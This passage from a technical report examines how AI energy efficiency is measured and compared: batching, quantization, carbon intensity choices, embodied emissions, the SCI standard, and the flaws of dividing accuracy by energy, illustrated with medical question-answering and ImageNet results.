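Changing the software shifted the models' positions much more than changing the GPU did. A correlation of 0.92 is easy to reach when energy use varies by a factor of 10,000, and similar models can still readily change order.

At full load, all the classifiers drew roughly the GPU's maximum power, which was 250 watts for the A100. Doubling a model's speed at that power halves its energy per image, so running time is a good substitute for energy when the GPU is at full load. Poddar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between running time and energy for a single language model, although the energy used per second differed somewhat between tasks.

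None of these errors is large enough to overturn the study's finding of diminishing returns. Each later step in accuracy took about ten times the energy, so even a threefold error would leave a threefold increase. Giving a model larger versions of the same images also raised energy use almost in proportion to image size, for very little extra accuracy. Extending the fitted curve to 100% accuracy, far beyond the data, gives 207,000 kWh to classify one image, more than it took to train OLMo 2 7B. This figure is not a forecast, but it shows how steep the curve is.

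### Batching, precision and serving software for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. If the GPU processes requests together in a batch, one fetch serves all of them. Chung, Wu and colleagues (*Where Do the Joules Go?*, 2026) measured 46 models that generate text, images or video, in 1,858 configurations, and found that larger batches could cut a language model's energy per token to between a third and a fifth. But with larger batches, each user waits longer for each token.

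Batch size also decides whether quantization saves energy. Chung and colleagues compared models that store their numbers in 8 bits with versions that use 16:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy with 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The 8-bit versions need extra steps to convert numbers between formats, which are worthwhile only when the GPU has enough work. In tests reported in *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026), one 8-bit method often used two to three times as much energy as ordinary 32-bit numbers while generating text. For language models, Li and colleagues' advice to quantize whenever the hardware supports it therefore needs the added condition that the GPU has enough work.

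Quantization can affect energy use more by freeing memory for larger batches than it does directly. Poddar and colleagues found that 4-bit models used almost twice as much energy as the originals at the same batch size. But the smaller models left room for a batch of 256 instead of 64, and with the larger batch they used a third as much energy as the originals.

Serving software, which receives users' requests and groups them into batches, can affect energy use more than the choice of model. When Delavande and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B one request at a time with a standard research library, it used 0.12 Wh per request. With serving software it used 0.0096 Wh, or 12.5 times less. The 70-billion-parameter version, running on four GPUs with the serving software, used as little as 0.024 Wh. Comparing that with the first figure would make the larger model look five times more efficient than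 the smaller one.

They report that sending requests exactly half a second apart reduced the energy to 0.0011 Wh each, about 100 times less than at first. This figure is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. They also put the GPU's idle power at about 120 watts, so an idle GPU would use 60 joules, or 0.017 Wh, in half a second. That is 15 times the reported energy per request, so the figure must leave out most of the idle time between requests.

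Newer hardware usually uses less energy. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at the same limits on waiting time, and the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The exceptions were mainly at tight limits, because spreading the work over several H100s was more efficient there.

Published figures also go out of date quickly. Tschand and colleagues report that energy efficiency on two language-model tests improved more than 100-fold in about a year. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that many benchmarks tend to overestimate the energy use of busy commercial services because they lack the large batches and steady traffic of those services.

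### Fixed settings or best settings?

To find out whether one change to a model saves energy, a researcher should keep everything else the same: the individual card, software version, batch size, inputs, meter, and number precision (unless precision is the change being tested).

Someone choosing a model to deploy should run each one at its own best setting, since that is how it would be used. Poddar's 4-bit models lose by nearly two to one at a fixed batch size but win by three to one at their best batch size. Both results are correct, but only the second helps a company with plenty of requests decide which version to run. On a drone that has to react to each image as it arrives, the right batch size is one, and the 4-bit model really is at a disadvantage.

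The best settings for different methods are comparable only under the same limit on response time. Otherwise, a method could score better by making users wait longer. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) tests many configurations of each model and picks the one that uses the least energy within a chosen response time. Researchers should also check accuracy at the chosen setting, because quantization can change it. Each method should get the same amount of tuning. If researchers optimise their own method's software but run the older method with default settings, they could easily mistake a fourfold saving from software for a better method.

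### When is a difference too small to report?

Accuracy and energy both vary between repeated runs, and the ratio inherits both errors. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the plain ratio R is accuracy A divided by energy E, and the two errors are small and unrelated, their standard errors (s) combine like this:

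**(s_R ÷ R)² ≈ (s_A ÷ A)² + (s_E ÷ E)²**

Independent errors of 1% in accuracy and 3% in energy give an error of about 3.2% in the ratio. But in training the two errors may be related, because a run that happens to last longer may use more energy and also score higher. It is then safer to calculate the ratio for each run and use the spread of those ratios.

For two methods, the squared errors of their ratios add in the same way. A common rule of thumb is to report a difference only if it is at least twice the combined error. Repeating the runs reduces random error but not the distortions in the first table, so the difference should exceed those as well.

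In the medical tests by Sudhi and colleagues, the measurements are uncertain enough that two of the models should count as tied. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.59% (± 2.93) with 0.038 kWh, and Qwen3 4B scored 68.56% (± 3.08) with 0.040 kWh. The ratios are 1,831 and 1,714 points per kWh, so Llama leads by 7%. If the ± figures are standard errors, the combined error from accuracy alone is 6%, and the lead would have to be at least 12% to separate the models. The energy figures are reported without an error range, and CodeCarbon could add a distortion of up to 14%.

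A marginal ratio is much less certain, because it depends on the difference between two accuracies. Qwen3 14B scored 5.1 points more than Llama 3.1 8B and used 0.039 kWh more, which gives 132 points per extra kWh. The gain in accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the marginal ratio has an error of nearly 80%, compared with about 4% for each model's plain ratio. These percentages include only the error in accuracy. Comparing the models' answers question by question would probably reduce the marginal ratio's error, since both models answered the same questions.

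## When does counting carbon give a different answer from counting energy?

Counting carbon can rank methods differently from counting energy when the methods used electricity with different carbon intensities or occupied different amounts of hardware. In any other comparison, a carbon figure is an energy figure in different units.

### From energy to emissions

The full calculation multiplies the energy a machine uses by two factors, then adds a share of the emissions from making the machine:

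**emissions = energy × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity + embodied share**

The overhead factor, known as power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the electricity entering the data centre divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Strubell's group used 1.58, while *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, assumes 1.1. If one method uses 30% less energy than another but runs in a building with a factor of 1.58, while the other runs in a building with a factor of 1.1, the first method draws slightly more electricity from the grid. Because the factor describes the building, a comparison of methods should use the same factor for every method.

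Carbon intensity is likewise the same for every method that runs on the same grid, so converting energy to carbon multiplies every figure by the same number. Classifier A uses 3 kWh and classifier B uses 0.3 kWh, so A's emissions from electricity are ten times B's at any intensity, and the order can't change unless embodied emissions are included. *AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026) uses a fixed 400 grams per kWh for all its models. Its score also applies min-max normalisation to the emissions, so any other fixed value would give the same scores.

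### When the less efficient method runs on a cleaner grid

Suppose classifier A runs in Sweden, at the 36 grams per kWh used earlier, and classifier B runs in Poland. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) puts Poland at about 700 grams. A emits 108 grams and B emits 210, so A gets 0.81 points of accuracy per gram and B gets 0.40. A's accuracy per gram is about twice B's, although its accuracy per kWh was only about a tenth of B's. The less efficient method has lower emissions when it runs on the cleaner grid and the ratio between the grids' carbon intensities (here 19) is larger than the ratio between the methods' energy use (here 10).

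Counting carbon gave a different answer from counting energy for two language models of about the same size, OPT from Meta and BLOOM from an open research collaboration. The LLaMA paper estimated the energy used to train each model and calculated the emissions twice, first with the carbon intensity of the model's own grid (231 grams per kilowatt-hour for OPT and 57 for BLOOM) and then with a US average of 385.

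| Model | Training energy (kWh) | Emissions on its own grid (tonnes) | Emissions at the US average (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 356,000 | 82 | 137 |
| BLOOM | 475,000 | 27 | 183 |

BLOOM used a third more energy but emitted a third as much carbon. *LLaMA* uses the last column to compare the models and deliberately leaves out location, to estimate what each would have emitted in the same data centre.

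Outsiders' estimates of carbon emissions can be badly wrong when they have to guess where a model was trained. *BLOOM* (2022) reported 25 tonnes of carbon emissions from training the model. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tonnes, against a reference range of 50 to 80, and attributed the difference to its assumptions about the training location and electricity mix.

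BLOOM's low emissions mostly reflect where it was trained rather than how. OPT would have emitted about 20 tonnes if it had been trained on the same grid. Any ranking of published models by emissions has the same problem. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) collected details of 95 models in *Counting Carbon*. Some trained on hydroelectric power emitted about a hundredth as much as others that used similar amounts of energy from coal or gas, so ranking the models by emissions would largely rank them by location.

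Counting carbon can give a different answer from counting energy when one method is easier to move or postpone. A training run that can stop and restart could wait until wind supplies more of the electricity, while a voice assistant has to answer immediately. To measure that advantage fairly, researchers would have to use the same grid data for both methods and let each run whenever it could.

Carbon intensity is also useful for choosing which of several existing models to run. *GAR* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts each language model's accuracy, delay and emissions for every request, then picks the lowest-emission model that meets a minimum accuracy and a maximum delay. If all the models run on the same grid, this is the model that uses the least energy, so carbon intensity affects the basic choice only when the models are in different regions.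 Another version of the system has an emissions budget, so the grid's carbon intensity can affect the choice even when all the models are in one place.

### Yearly or hourly, average or marginal

The carbon intensity figure for a place depends on several choices, including the source. The Green Software Foundation puts Sweden at about 20 grams per kWh, a little over half the 36 used above.

The carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour swings widely with wind, sunshine and demand, and a yearly average hides this. Sheshanarayana and colleagues cite variation of up to tenfold across regions and times. With hourly figures, a method can look better just because it ran when electricity was cleaner. If one method uses 1 kWh at 400 grams per kWh and another uses 1.2 kWh at 200, the second emits 40% less despite using 20% more energy. Hourly data are right for deciding when to run a job, but a yearly average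 is better for comparing methods because it removes the effect of when each one ran.

Average intensity is the total emissions of a grid's power plants divided by the electricity they generate. Marginal intensity is the emissions per kWh of the plant that increases its output to meet extra demand. Suppose a grid gets 90% of its electricity from dams at 10 grams per kWh and 10% from gas at 500. The average is 59 grams, but if the dams are already at full output, an extra kWh comes from gas and emits 500. The choice of measure changes the result more than eightfold and could reverse a comparison between two grids.

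In principle, marginal intensity is the better guide to what a decision changes, but the marginal plant is hard to identify. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) explains that suppliers respond separately to prices, forecasts and conditions in neighbouring regions, so marginal figures are probabilistic estimates. It judges them too uncertain for scheduling computer jobs. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days a week apart in January 2023. Average intensity followed a similar pattern on both days, while marginal intensity varied a great deal. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) calls marginal intensity a poor metric for carbon accounting.

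### The physical grid or purchased certificates?

Companies can also buy renewable energy certificates, or sign contracts with wind and solar farms, and then claim that electricity as their own. Location-based accounting excludes these purchases and uses the emissions rate of the local grid, while market-based accounting includes them.

With market-based accounting, a company that buys enough certificates can report zero emissions from electricity. If it also leaves out embodied emissions, calculating accuracy per gram means dividing by zero, so the measure can't distinguish wasteful methods from efficient ones. The purchases also may not match the electricity in use at the time. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, points out that "100% renewable" has come to mean a yearly total rather than the power running the servers.

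Buying renewable power also changes other customers' carbon figures. If other customers have already claimed all the solar power on a grid, market-based accounting assigns a job run at noon only the remaining electricity. *The Green Mirage* (2024) found that the carbon savings from moving jobs to cleaner times or places shrink as the share of renewable power under contract rises, and in some cases become negative. Its calculations assume the extreme case where buyers have contracted all the renewable power.

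Location-based accounting is better for comparing methods because it gives no credit for clean energy bought by a method's owner. Many published figures mix the two approaches, though. For example, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia used grid data for most models but the cloud companies' own information for models trained on their platforms.

### Fixed reference values

A fixed intensity avoids all these choices, but the values in use differ widely. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use and emissions of commercial language models, assumes by default that an on-site gas plant supplies the power. The last column below shows each intensity multiplied by the overhead factor.

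| Source | Electricity assumed | Grams per kWh | Overhead | Grams per kWh used by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santosh and colleagues | rough world average | 400 | none | 400 |
| *LLaMA* | US average | 385 | 1.1 | 424 |
| Strubell and colleagues | US average | 433 | 1.58 | 684 |
| Sustainable AI Group | gas plant on site | 640 | 1.45 | 928 |

Classifier A's 3 kWh comes to 1.2 kilograms of emissions using the first row and 2.8 using the last. Either row works for comparing A with B, as long as both classifiers use the same one. Taking A's emissions from one tool and B's from another can distort the comparison by a factor of 2.3.

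Neither value is obviously wrong. Santosh and colleagues chose 400 grams because recent estimates of the world average lie between about 350 and 450, although Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia gave 475 three years earlier. A gas plant is a sensible assumption for a data centre that generates its own power, and dashboard users can change that assumption.

The safest course is to publish the energy figure and the location and let readers apply their own carbon intensity. The Green Software Foundation promotes a carbon measure but concedes that there is a reasonable case for measuring energy alone. Energy is easier to verify and to compare across borders, and saving it is worthwhile on any grid. The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act cover energy but not emissions.

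### Embodied emissions

Embodied emissions can reverse a ranking even when two methods run on the same machine and the same grid. The usual calculation spreads the emissions from making and disposing of a machine over its working life:

**embodied share = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected life) × share of the machine reserved**

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives the example of a device with 1,000 kilograms of embodied emissions and a four-year life. Each hour of use accounts for about 28.5 grams of those emissions.

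Suppose a fast method occupies that whole machine for one hour at 1,000 watts, and a slow one occupies it for three hours at 300 watts. The slow method uses 10% less energy (0.9 kWh against 1 kWh) but takes on three times the embodied emissions. With no data-centre overhead, the totals are:

| Carbon intensity (grams per kWh) | Fast method (grams) | Slow method (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (Sweden) | 65 | 118 |
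| 400 (Santosh and colleagues) | 429 | 446 |
| 640 (CLEER default) | 669 | 662 |
| 700 (Poland) | 729 | 716 |

The ranking reverses at a carbon intensity of about 571 grams per kWh, so the two fixed reference values give opposite winners. Once a total includes embodied emissions, the choice of carbon intensity can change which method ranks first. On a cleaner grid, the hardware's embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total.

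Estimates of the embodied share for real data centres vary almost as much. The Green Software Foundation quotes a range from about 10% to over 60% of lifetime emissions and adds that few manufacturers publish the data needed to calculate the share.

The best evidence of a reversal comes from chip design. Wang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Aware Transformers Through Joint Model-Hardware Optimization*, used a program that designs a model and its chip together. The program shrank versions of the image-and-text model CLIP and varied the chip's number of processing units and amount of memory. One search minimised energy and another minimised total emissions over three years of use.

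Optimising for energy produced a design with total emissions of 0.50 kilograms, while optimising for carbon produced one with 0.46 kilograms at the same accuracy on a quick test. The carbon-optimised design uses a chip with a quarter as many processing units. Manufacturing this chip emits less carbon, but each inference takes 12.6 milliseconds instead of 3.9. At all four accuracy levels reported, the energy-optimised design had total emissions 3% to 14% higher.

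These are small differences between simulated designs. At the lowest accuracy level, a search that balanced carbon and speed found a design with slightly lower emissions than the search that minimized carbon alone, so the searches don't always find the true minimum. The energy search very likely found designs that use less energy, but the paper doesn't list each design's energy use, so readers can't check how much less.

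The result also depends on how much people use the device. Wang and colleagues assumed one inference per second on the Californian grid, and running their smallest model produced only about 20% of its emissions. At ten inferences per second, that share would rise to about 71%, and saving energy would matter much more. They also found that on smaller, less powerful chips, minimising energy and minimising emissions led to similar designs.

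Embodied emissions belong in the comparison for someone designing a chip or buying servers. A researcher choosing between two methods to run on an existing server can't undo the emissions from making it, but the choice can affect future purchases. A method that occupies the server for three times as long may mean the group needs another one sooner. This effect matters on a busy cluster but is close to zero on a machine that would otherwise sit idle.

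### The Software Carbon Intensity standard

The Green Software Foundation, a nonprofit under the Linux Foundation, combined operational and embodied emissions in one measure. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in March 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031. The formula is:

**SCI = (E × I + M) per R**

E is energy, including any data-centre overhead, I is carbon intensity, M is the share of embodied carbon, and R is the functional unit, such as a request, a user or a training run. A lower score is better.

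The current specification excludes certificates, power contracts and offsets, and it counts the energy of all hardware reserved for a job, even when idle. It recommends detailed data but allows yearly figures, and it allows either average or marginal intensity. Two teams can therefore follow the specification and get very different scores for the same software. However, it requires anyone who claims an improvement to calculate the before and after scores in the same way.

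An extension called SCI for AI is finished but doesn't yet appear to be an ISO standard. According to *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, it was ratified at the end of 2025, and the Green Software Foundation planned to submit it to ISO in the second quarter of 2026. When the Green Software Foundation (2026) announced a training programme in October 2026, it listed SCI for AI among the courses but described only the original specification as an ISO publication.

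The extension has separate scores for developing a model and for using it, which avoids having to spread training emissions over an unknown number of requests. According to *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, different ways of spreading them can give figures that differ tenfold for the same training run.

Neither score takes accuracy into account. The units for using a model include a token, an image, a page and an inference, so a classifier that guessed at random would score very well. The original standard lets users choose their own unit and does not seem to rule out "per correct answer". With that unit, classifier A would score 0.49 milligrams and B 0.05 on the Danish grid, ignoring embodied emissions.

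The development units, which are emissions per FLOP, per training token or per parameter, have a worse problem, because wasteful training can score well on them. Doing every calculation twice would double the emissions but leave the score per FLOP unchanged. According to the LLaMA paper, training the 7-billion-parameter model emitted 14 tonnes and training the 13-billion-parameter model emitted 23. That is 2.0 tonnes per billion parameters for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger, so the larger model scores better even though training it emitted 64% more.

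### Lower emissions per answer, higher emissions in total

A common objection to all such ratios is the rebound effect, in which making something more efficient also makes it cheaper, so people use more of it. If a company replaces classifier A with B, its energy per image falls by 90%. If it then processes three times as many images, total energy falls by only 70%, and if it processes twelve times as many, the total rises by 20%.

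Total emissions have risen. Cruz, writing for a consultancy on energy-efficient software, used company data to show that the four biggest cloud and AI providers emit roughly 60–80% more than they did around the time of their climate pledges, mostly made in 2019 or 2020. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* reports that emissions from training have grown too, although Patterson and colleagues had predicted a plateau and then a decline. Its figures rely on estimates where developers published too little, and they leave out trial runs and inference.

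This evidence fits a rebound effect but doesn't establish one. Use could have grown just as fast because the models became more capable or because companies put them into more products. Measuring the rebound requires an estimate of how much people would have used AI if it had stayed less efficient, which can't be worked out from a rising total.

Another good reply, which holds whatever the size of the effect, is that we compare methods to find which emits less for the same work. B emits less for a given million photographs on the same grid, however many more photographs people classify next year. Fuel economy figures for cars are useful in the same way, although they don't predict how far anyone will drive.

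The reply doesn't apply to the claim that switching to B will cut a company's emissions. Supporting that claim requires a forecast of how many images the company would process with each method, and the claim is false if B's lower cost leads the company to process more than ten times as many.

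## What goes wrong when accuracy is simply divided by energy?

Dividing accuracy by energy tends to rank the smallest models first, even when they are barely better than guessing. The ratio measures the number of correct answers per unit of energy, which is the right comparison for some uses. It fails when wrong answers do harm or when the models differ greatly in energy use.

### What the ratio measures

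If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and uses 100 watt-hours (Wh), it gives 7 correct answers per Wh. The inverse, 0.14 Wh per correct answer, ranks models in the same order.

Mehlin and colleagues list the ratio in their survey as "accuracy per joule". Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, used it to compare small language models on mathematics questions. On a set of 644 school questions, Gemma 3 4B answered 67.5% correctly and gave 4.84 correct answers per Wh. Qwen3 4B answered 78.3% correctly but gave only 1.42 correct answers per Wh, largely because it wrote about four times as much text per question.

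The energy total has to include failed attempts. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) divides the energy of all attempts, failed or not, by the number of tasks that pass a check. Suppose an AI agent succeeds half the time, using 10 Wh when it succeeds and 30 Wh when it fails. Each completed task then takes 40 Wh on average, four times the figure from counting only successful attempts.

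### When it is the right quantity

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, show what the ratio means for someone who can keep trying. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent of the last, it needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct answer. They work in dollars, but the same sum works for energy. If each attempt uses energy e:

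**expected energy for one correct answer = e ÷ p**

Energy divided by accuracy, the inverse of the plain ratio, is the right measure when somebody can recognise a correct answer, discard wrong ones without loss and try again. Writing a program that has to pass a set of automatic tests comes close to meeting these conditions.

Dividing accuracy by energy also assumes that checking an answer takes almost no energy. Suppose model X is right 20% of the time and uses 1 Wh per attempt, while model Y is right 80% of the time and uses 5 Wh. X needs 5 Wh per correct answer and Y needs 6.25 Wh, so X ranks higher. If checking each attempt takes another 1 Wh, X needs 10 Wh and Y needs 7.5 Wh, which reverses the ranking.

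The assumption of independent attempts is harder to satisfy. A model with 50% accuracy on a test might be right half the time on every question, or always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Trying again is useless in the second case, but accuracy divided by energy is the same in both. Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating p, the probability of a correct answer, for each question from repeated attempts. They also include the cost of hiring a human expert, because otherwise the expected cost would be infinite for any question that no model can answer.

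### What changes once an error has a cost

Suppose that somebody still catches every wrong answer, but each one costs c, measured in the same units as e. The model gives (1 − p) ÷ p wrong answers on average before a correct one, so the expected total becomes:

**(e + c × (1 − p)) ÷ p**

When c is zero, this is the earlier formula. As c grows, energy matters less, until the most accurate model always ranks first. Classifier A uses 0.003 Wh per photograph and classifier B uses 0.0003 Wh. B ranks higher if errors cost nothing, but A overtakes it once an error costs as much as 0.11 Wh of electricity, about 0.0014 cents at the US price used earlier.

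Often nobody can tell which answers are wrong, so there is no point in trying again. The method of Zellinger and Thomson, which puts a price on each error, covers this case. If waiting time doesn't matter, the model that costs more to run is the better choice when:

**price of an error > extra running cost ÷ extra accuracy**

This condition depends only on the differences between the two models. The plain ratios aren't enough to choose between them, because they don't show how much accuracy the extra energy adds.

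### The goldfish and the 270-million-parameter model

Yang and colleagues considered the plain ratio for their 1,200 image classifiers and pointed out its most obvious fault: a program that is almost always wrong can score well by using very little energy. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a program that labels every photograph "goldfish" would be right 0.1% of the time. Classifier B scores 283 points per kWh on its million photographs. The goldfish program would score higher if it used less than 0.35 Wh on the whole million, which should be easy because it doesn't analyze the photographs.

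The problem is even simpler in training. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024), in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, define efficiency as accuracy divided by training energy. They concede that the result depends on the network's size and on when training stops, so they average over a series of experiments. An untrained network that sorts pictures into ten equally common categories is right about 10% of the time and has used no training energy, so its ratio is infinite.

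Real models can score close to what random guessing would achieve. In *Tug of Watts*, a medical study by Sudhi and colleagues, 13 language models answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows their results before fine-tuning. The last column subtracts 25 points from the accuracy, roughly the score for guessing among four options, before dividing by energy.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Energy (kWh) | Points per kWh | Points above 25, per kWh |
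|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.69 | 0.012 | 3,391 | 1,308 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.87 | 0.022 | 2,767 | 1,630 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.83 | 0.023 | 2,384 | 1,297 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.73 | 0.022 | 2,215 | 1,079 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.18 | 0.026 | 1,968 | 1,007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.59 | 0.038 | 1,831 | 1,173 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.56 | 0.040 | 1,714 | 1,089 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 24.89 | 0.015 | 1,659 | −7 |
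| Gemma 3 4B | 55.15 | 0.046 | 1,199 | 655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.30 | 0.023 | 1,187 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.06 | 0.060 | 1,151 | 734 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.13 | 0.066 | 1,017 | 638 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.73 | 0.077 | 971 | 646 |

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest ratio of accuracy to energy, although it gets about six in ten questions wrong. Gemma 3 270M does no better than chance, which makes it too inaccurate to use for medical questions, but it has a higher ratio than five other models. One of them is Qwen3 14B, the most accurate model, which scores 971 to Gemma's 1,659.

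An inaccurate model can score poorly on the ratio even when it uses little energy. In the mathematics tests by Powers and colleagues, Phi-3 3.8B typically used the least energy per question on two of the three sets, but it was right so rarely that it had the lowest ratio on all three. It got 2.5% of the school questions right and gave 0.20 correct answers per Wh, though they suspect that their prompt may not have suited it. A model that can't solve the problems scores close to zero when the answer is a number, but it gets about a quarter of multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

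### Accuracy stops at 100%, energy doesn't

Dividing accuracy by energy gives accuracy very little influence on the ranking, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% while energy use has no upper limit. Llama 3.2 1B scores 40.69%, so a perfect model would be only 2.46 times as accurate. Any model that uses more than 2.46 times as much energy, or about 0.0295 kWh, therefore ranks below it even if it answers every question correctly. Six of the other twelve models use more than that.

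The effect is stronger when energy varies more. On ImageNet, the tenfold increases in energy described earlier raise accuracy from about 40% to 80%, 87% and 90%. If the first model uses one unit of energy, the four ratios are 40, 8, 0.87 and 0.09. The 40% classifier ranks first by a wide margin, and it would still rank first even if the other three reached 100% accuracy.

The same fault appears when a single model is compared before and after fine-tuning. In the tests by Sudhi and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of all 13 models, but most then used more energy, and the plain ratio fell for 12 of them. Llama 3.2 3B gained less than half a percentage point for 73% more energy, so its lower ratio is fair. But the ratio also fell for Qwen3 4B, which went from 68.56% to 74.21% for 35% more energy, an exchange many users would accept.

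Barba Roque and Cruz (2025), in *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables*, criticise the ratio from the point of view of designers of brain implants that detect epileptic seizures. They point out that a good model and a poor one can have similar ratios if the poor one uses much less energy. They also imagine a new version of a model that raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 but uses twice as much energy. The ratio drops from 0.7 to 0.4 per unit of energy, which doesn't help a designer decide whether the better detection is worth a shorter battery life.

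Their implant also shows how much the ratio depends on which parts of a device are counted. They note that the model can use several orders of magnitude less power than the rest of the device. Suppose the rest of the implant uses 99 units of energy for each unit the old version of the model uses. The new version doubles the model's energy, so the total rises from 100 units to 101, and the ratio rises from 0.0070 to 0.0079. The new version therefore scores higher when we count the whole implant's energy, even though it scores much lower when we count only the model's.

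The ratio is safest when the models are about equally accurate. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested 134 combinations of language model and settings. Among the 29 that scored at least 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. Accuracy could explain little of that 33-fold gap, since scores between 80% and 100% differ by a factor of at most 1.25. In such a group, though, energy alone would give nearly the same ranking as the ratio.

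Across all the configurations, energy use ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh per correct answer, and the highest values came from models that answered almost nothing correctly. Yang and Armour, two of the ImageNet study's three researchers, now keep score and energy separate because a ratio can favour models that use little energy but perform poorly.

### Where should accuracy start from?

A ratio makes sense only if its numerator has a meaningful zero. Energy has one, because a machine that is switched off uses none. Zero accuracy is an odd baseline for a multiple-choice test, because a model could reliably get every question wrong only by identifying the correct answers.

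Some scores can be negative, and dividing a negative score by more energy makes the result look better. In the video game Pong, which Henderson's group used when ranking algorithms by reward per kWh, scores run from −21 to 21. An algorithm that scores −10 using 1 kWh gets −10 per kWh. If it uses another kilowatt-hour and scores the same, it gets −5 per kWh.

Chance correction moves the zero to the score for guessing. The usual formula is:

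**corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)**

On a single test, the division rescales every model's score by the same factor, so only the subtraction can change the ranking. In the medical table, the subtraction puts Gemma 3 270M last, where it belongs, and moves Llama 3.2 3B into first place, ahead of Llama 3.2 1B.

The score expected from chance is also debatable. Eight of the nine medical tests have four options per question, but the ninth has three (yes, no and maybe), so random guessing would average about 25.9%. Using that figure instead of 25% moves Qwen3 1.7B from third place to second, ahead of Llama 3.2 1B. Always choosing the most common answer might score higher than random guessing.

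Correcting for chance also doesn't reduce the influence of energy on the ratio. With 1,000 categories, chance accuracy is 0.1%, and after subtracting it, classifier B's score is still almost ten times classifier A's.

Accuracy could reasonably be measured from a baseline higher than chance. A hospital, for example, might count only the accuracy above that of its current system. The table below shows which medical model ranks first as the baseline rises.

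| Accuracy that counts as zero | Model with the highest ratio |
|---|---|
| Below 16.5% | Llama 3.2 1B |
| 16.5% to 48.9% | Llama 3.2 3B |
| 48.9% to 64.6% | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 64.6% to 74.7% | Qwen3 14B |

Four different models can win on the same measurements, and the only thing that changes is a number that most papers never discuss.

Percentage gains have the same weakness. Sudhi and colleagues report that going from the smallest to the largest fine-tuned Qwen3 model raises accuracy by 64%, from 49.52% to 81.03%, and energy use by 187%. They call gains like this marginal. If accuracy is measured from 25% instead of zero, the gain is 129%, and the trade-off looks much better.

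### Setting a minimum accuracy

Yang and colleagues suggested ranking only the models that reach a minimum accuracy, so that an inaccurate model can't rank highly just because it uses little energy. If the minimum for the medical questions is 65%, five models qualify, and Llama 3.1 8B ranks first with 1,831 points per kWh.

This works well when the application sets the minimum. But if a model is useless below a certain level and extra accuracy above it has no value, it is simpler to pick the qualifying model that uses the least energy, which here is also Llama 3.1 8B.

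Researchers who choose the minimum accuracy can easily choose which model ranks first. Raising the minimum from 65% to 70% leaves only Qwen3 14B, which ranked last when accuracy was simply divided by energy. Llama 3.1 8B misses 70% by 0.41 points, which is within measurement error, so repeating the test could put it back in first place. Llama 3.2 1B ranks first with a minimum of 40%, and Llama 3.2 3B ranks first with a minimum of 50%. Researchers should therefore state the minimum before they run the tests.

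### The marginal ratio

The condition from Zellinger and Thomson's formula leads to a different measure, the marginal ratio:

**marginal ratio = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (energy − baseline energy)**

Because it uses only differences, the choice of zero for accuracy no longer matters. The four models that led in turn above give these results:

| Step | Accuracy gained (points) | Extra energy (kWh) | Points per extra kWh |
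|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B | 20.18 | 0.010 | 2,018 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B | 8.72 | 0.016 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 14B | 5.14 | 0.039 | 132 |

Each step adds less accuracy per unit of energy than the one before, but that alone is no reason to refuse it. At 132 points per kWh, one more point of accuracy takes 7.6 Wh, which costs about a tenth of a cent. On tests of this size, a point means dozens more correct answers, and Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a single diagnostic error at $333. A hospital that cared only about errors and electricity would therefore choose Qwen3 14B, even though the plain ratio ranks it last.

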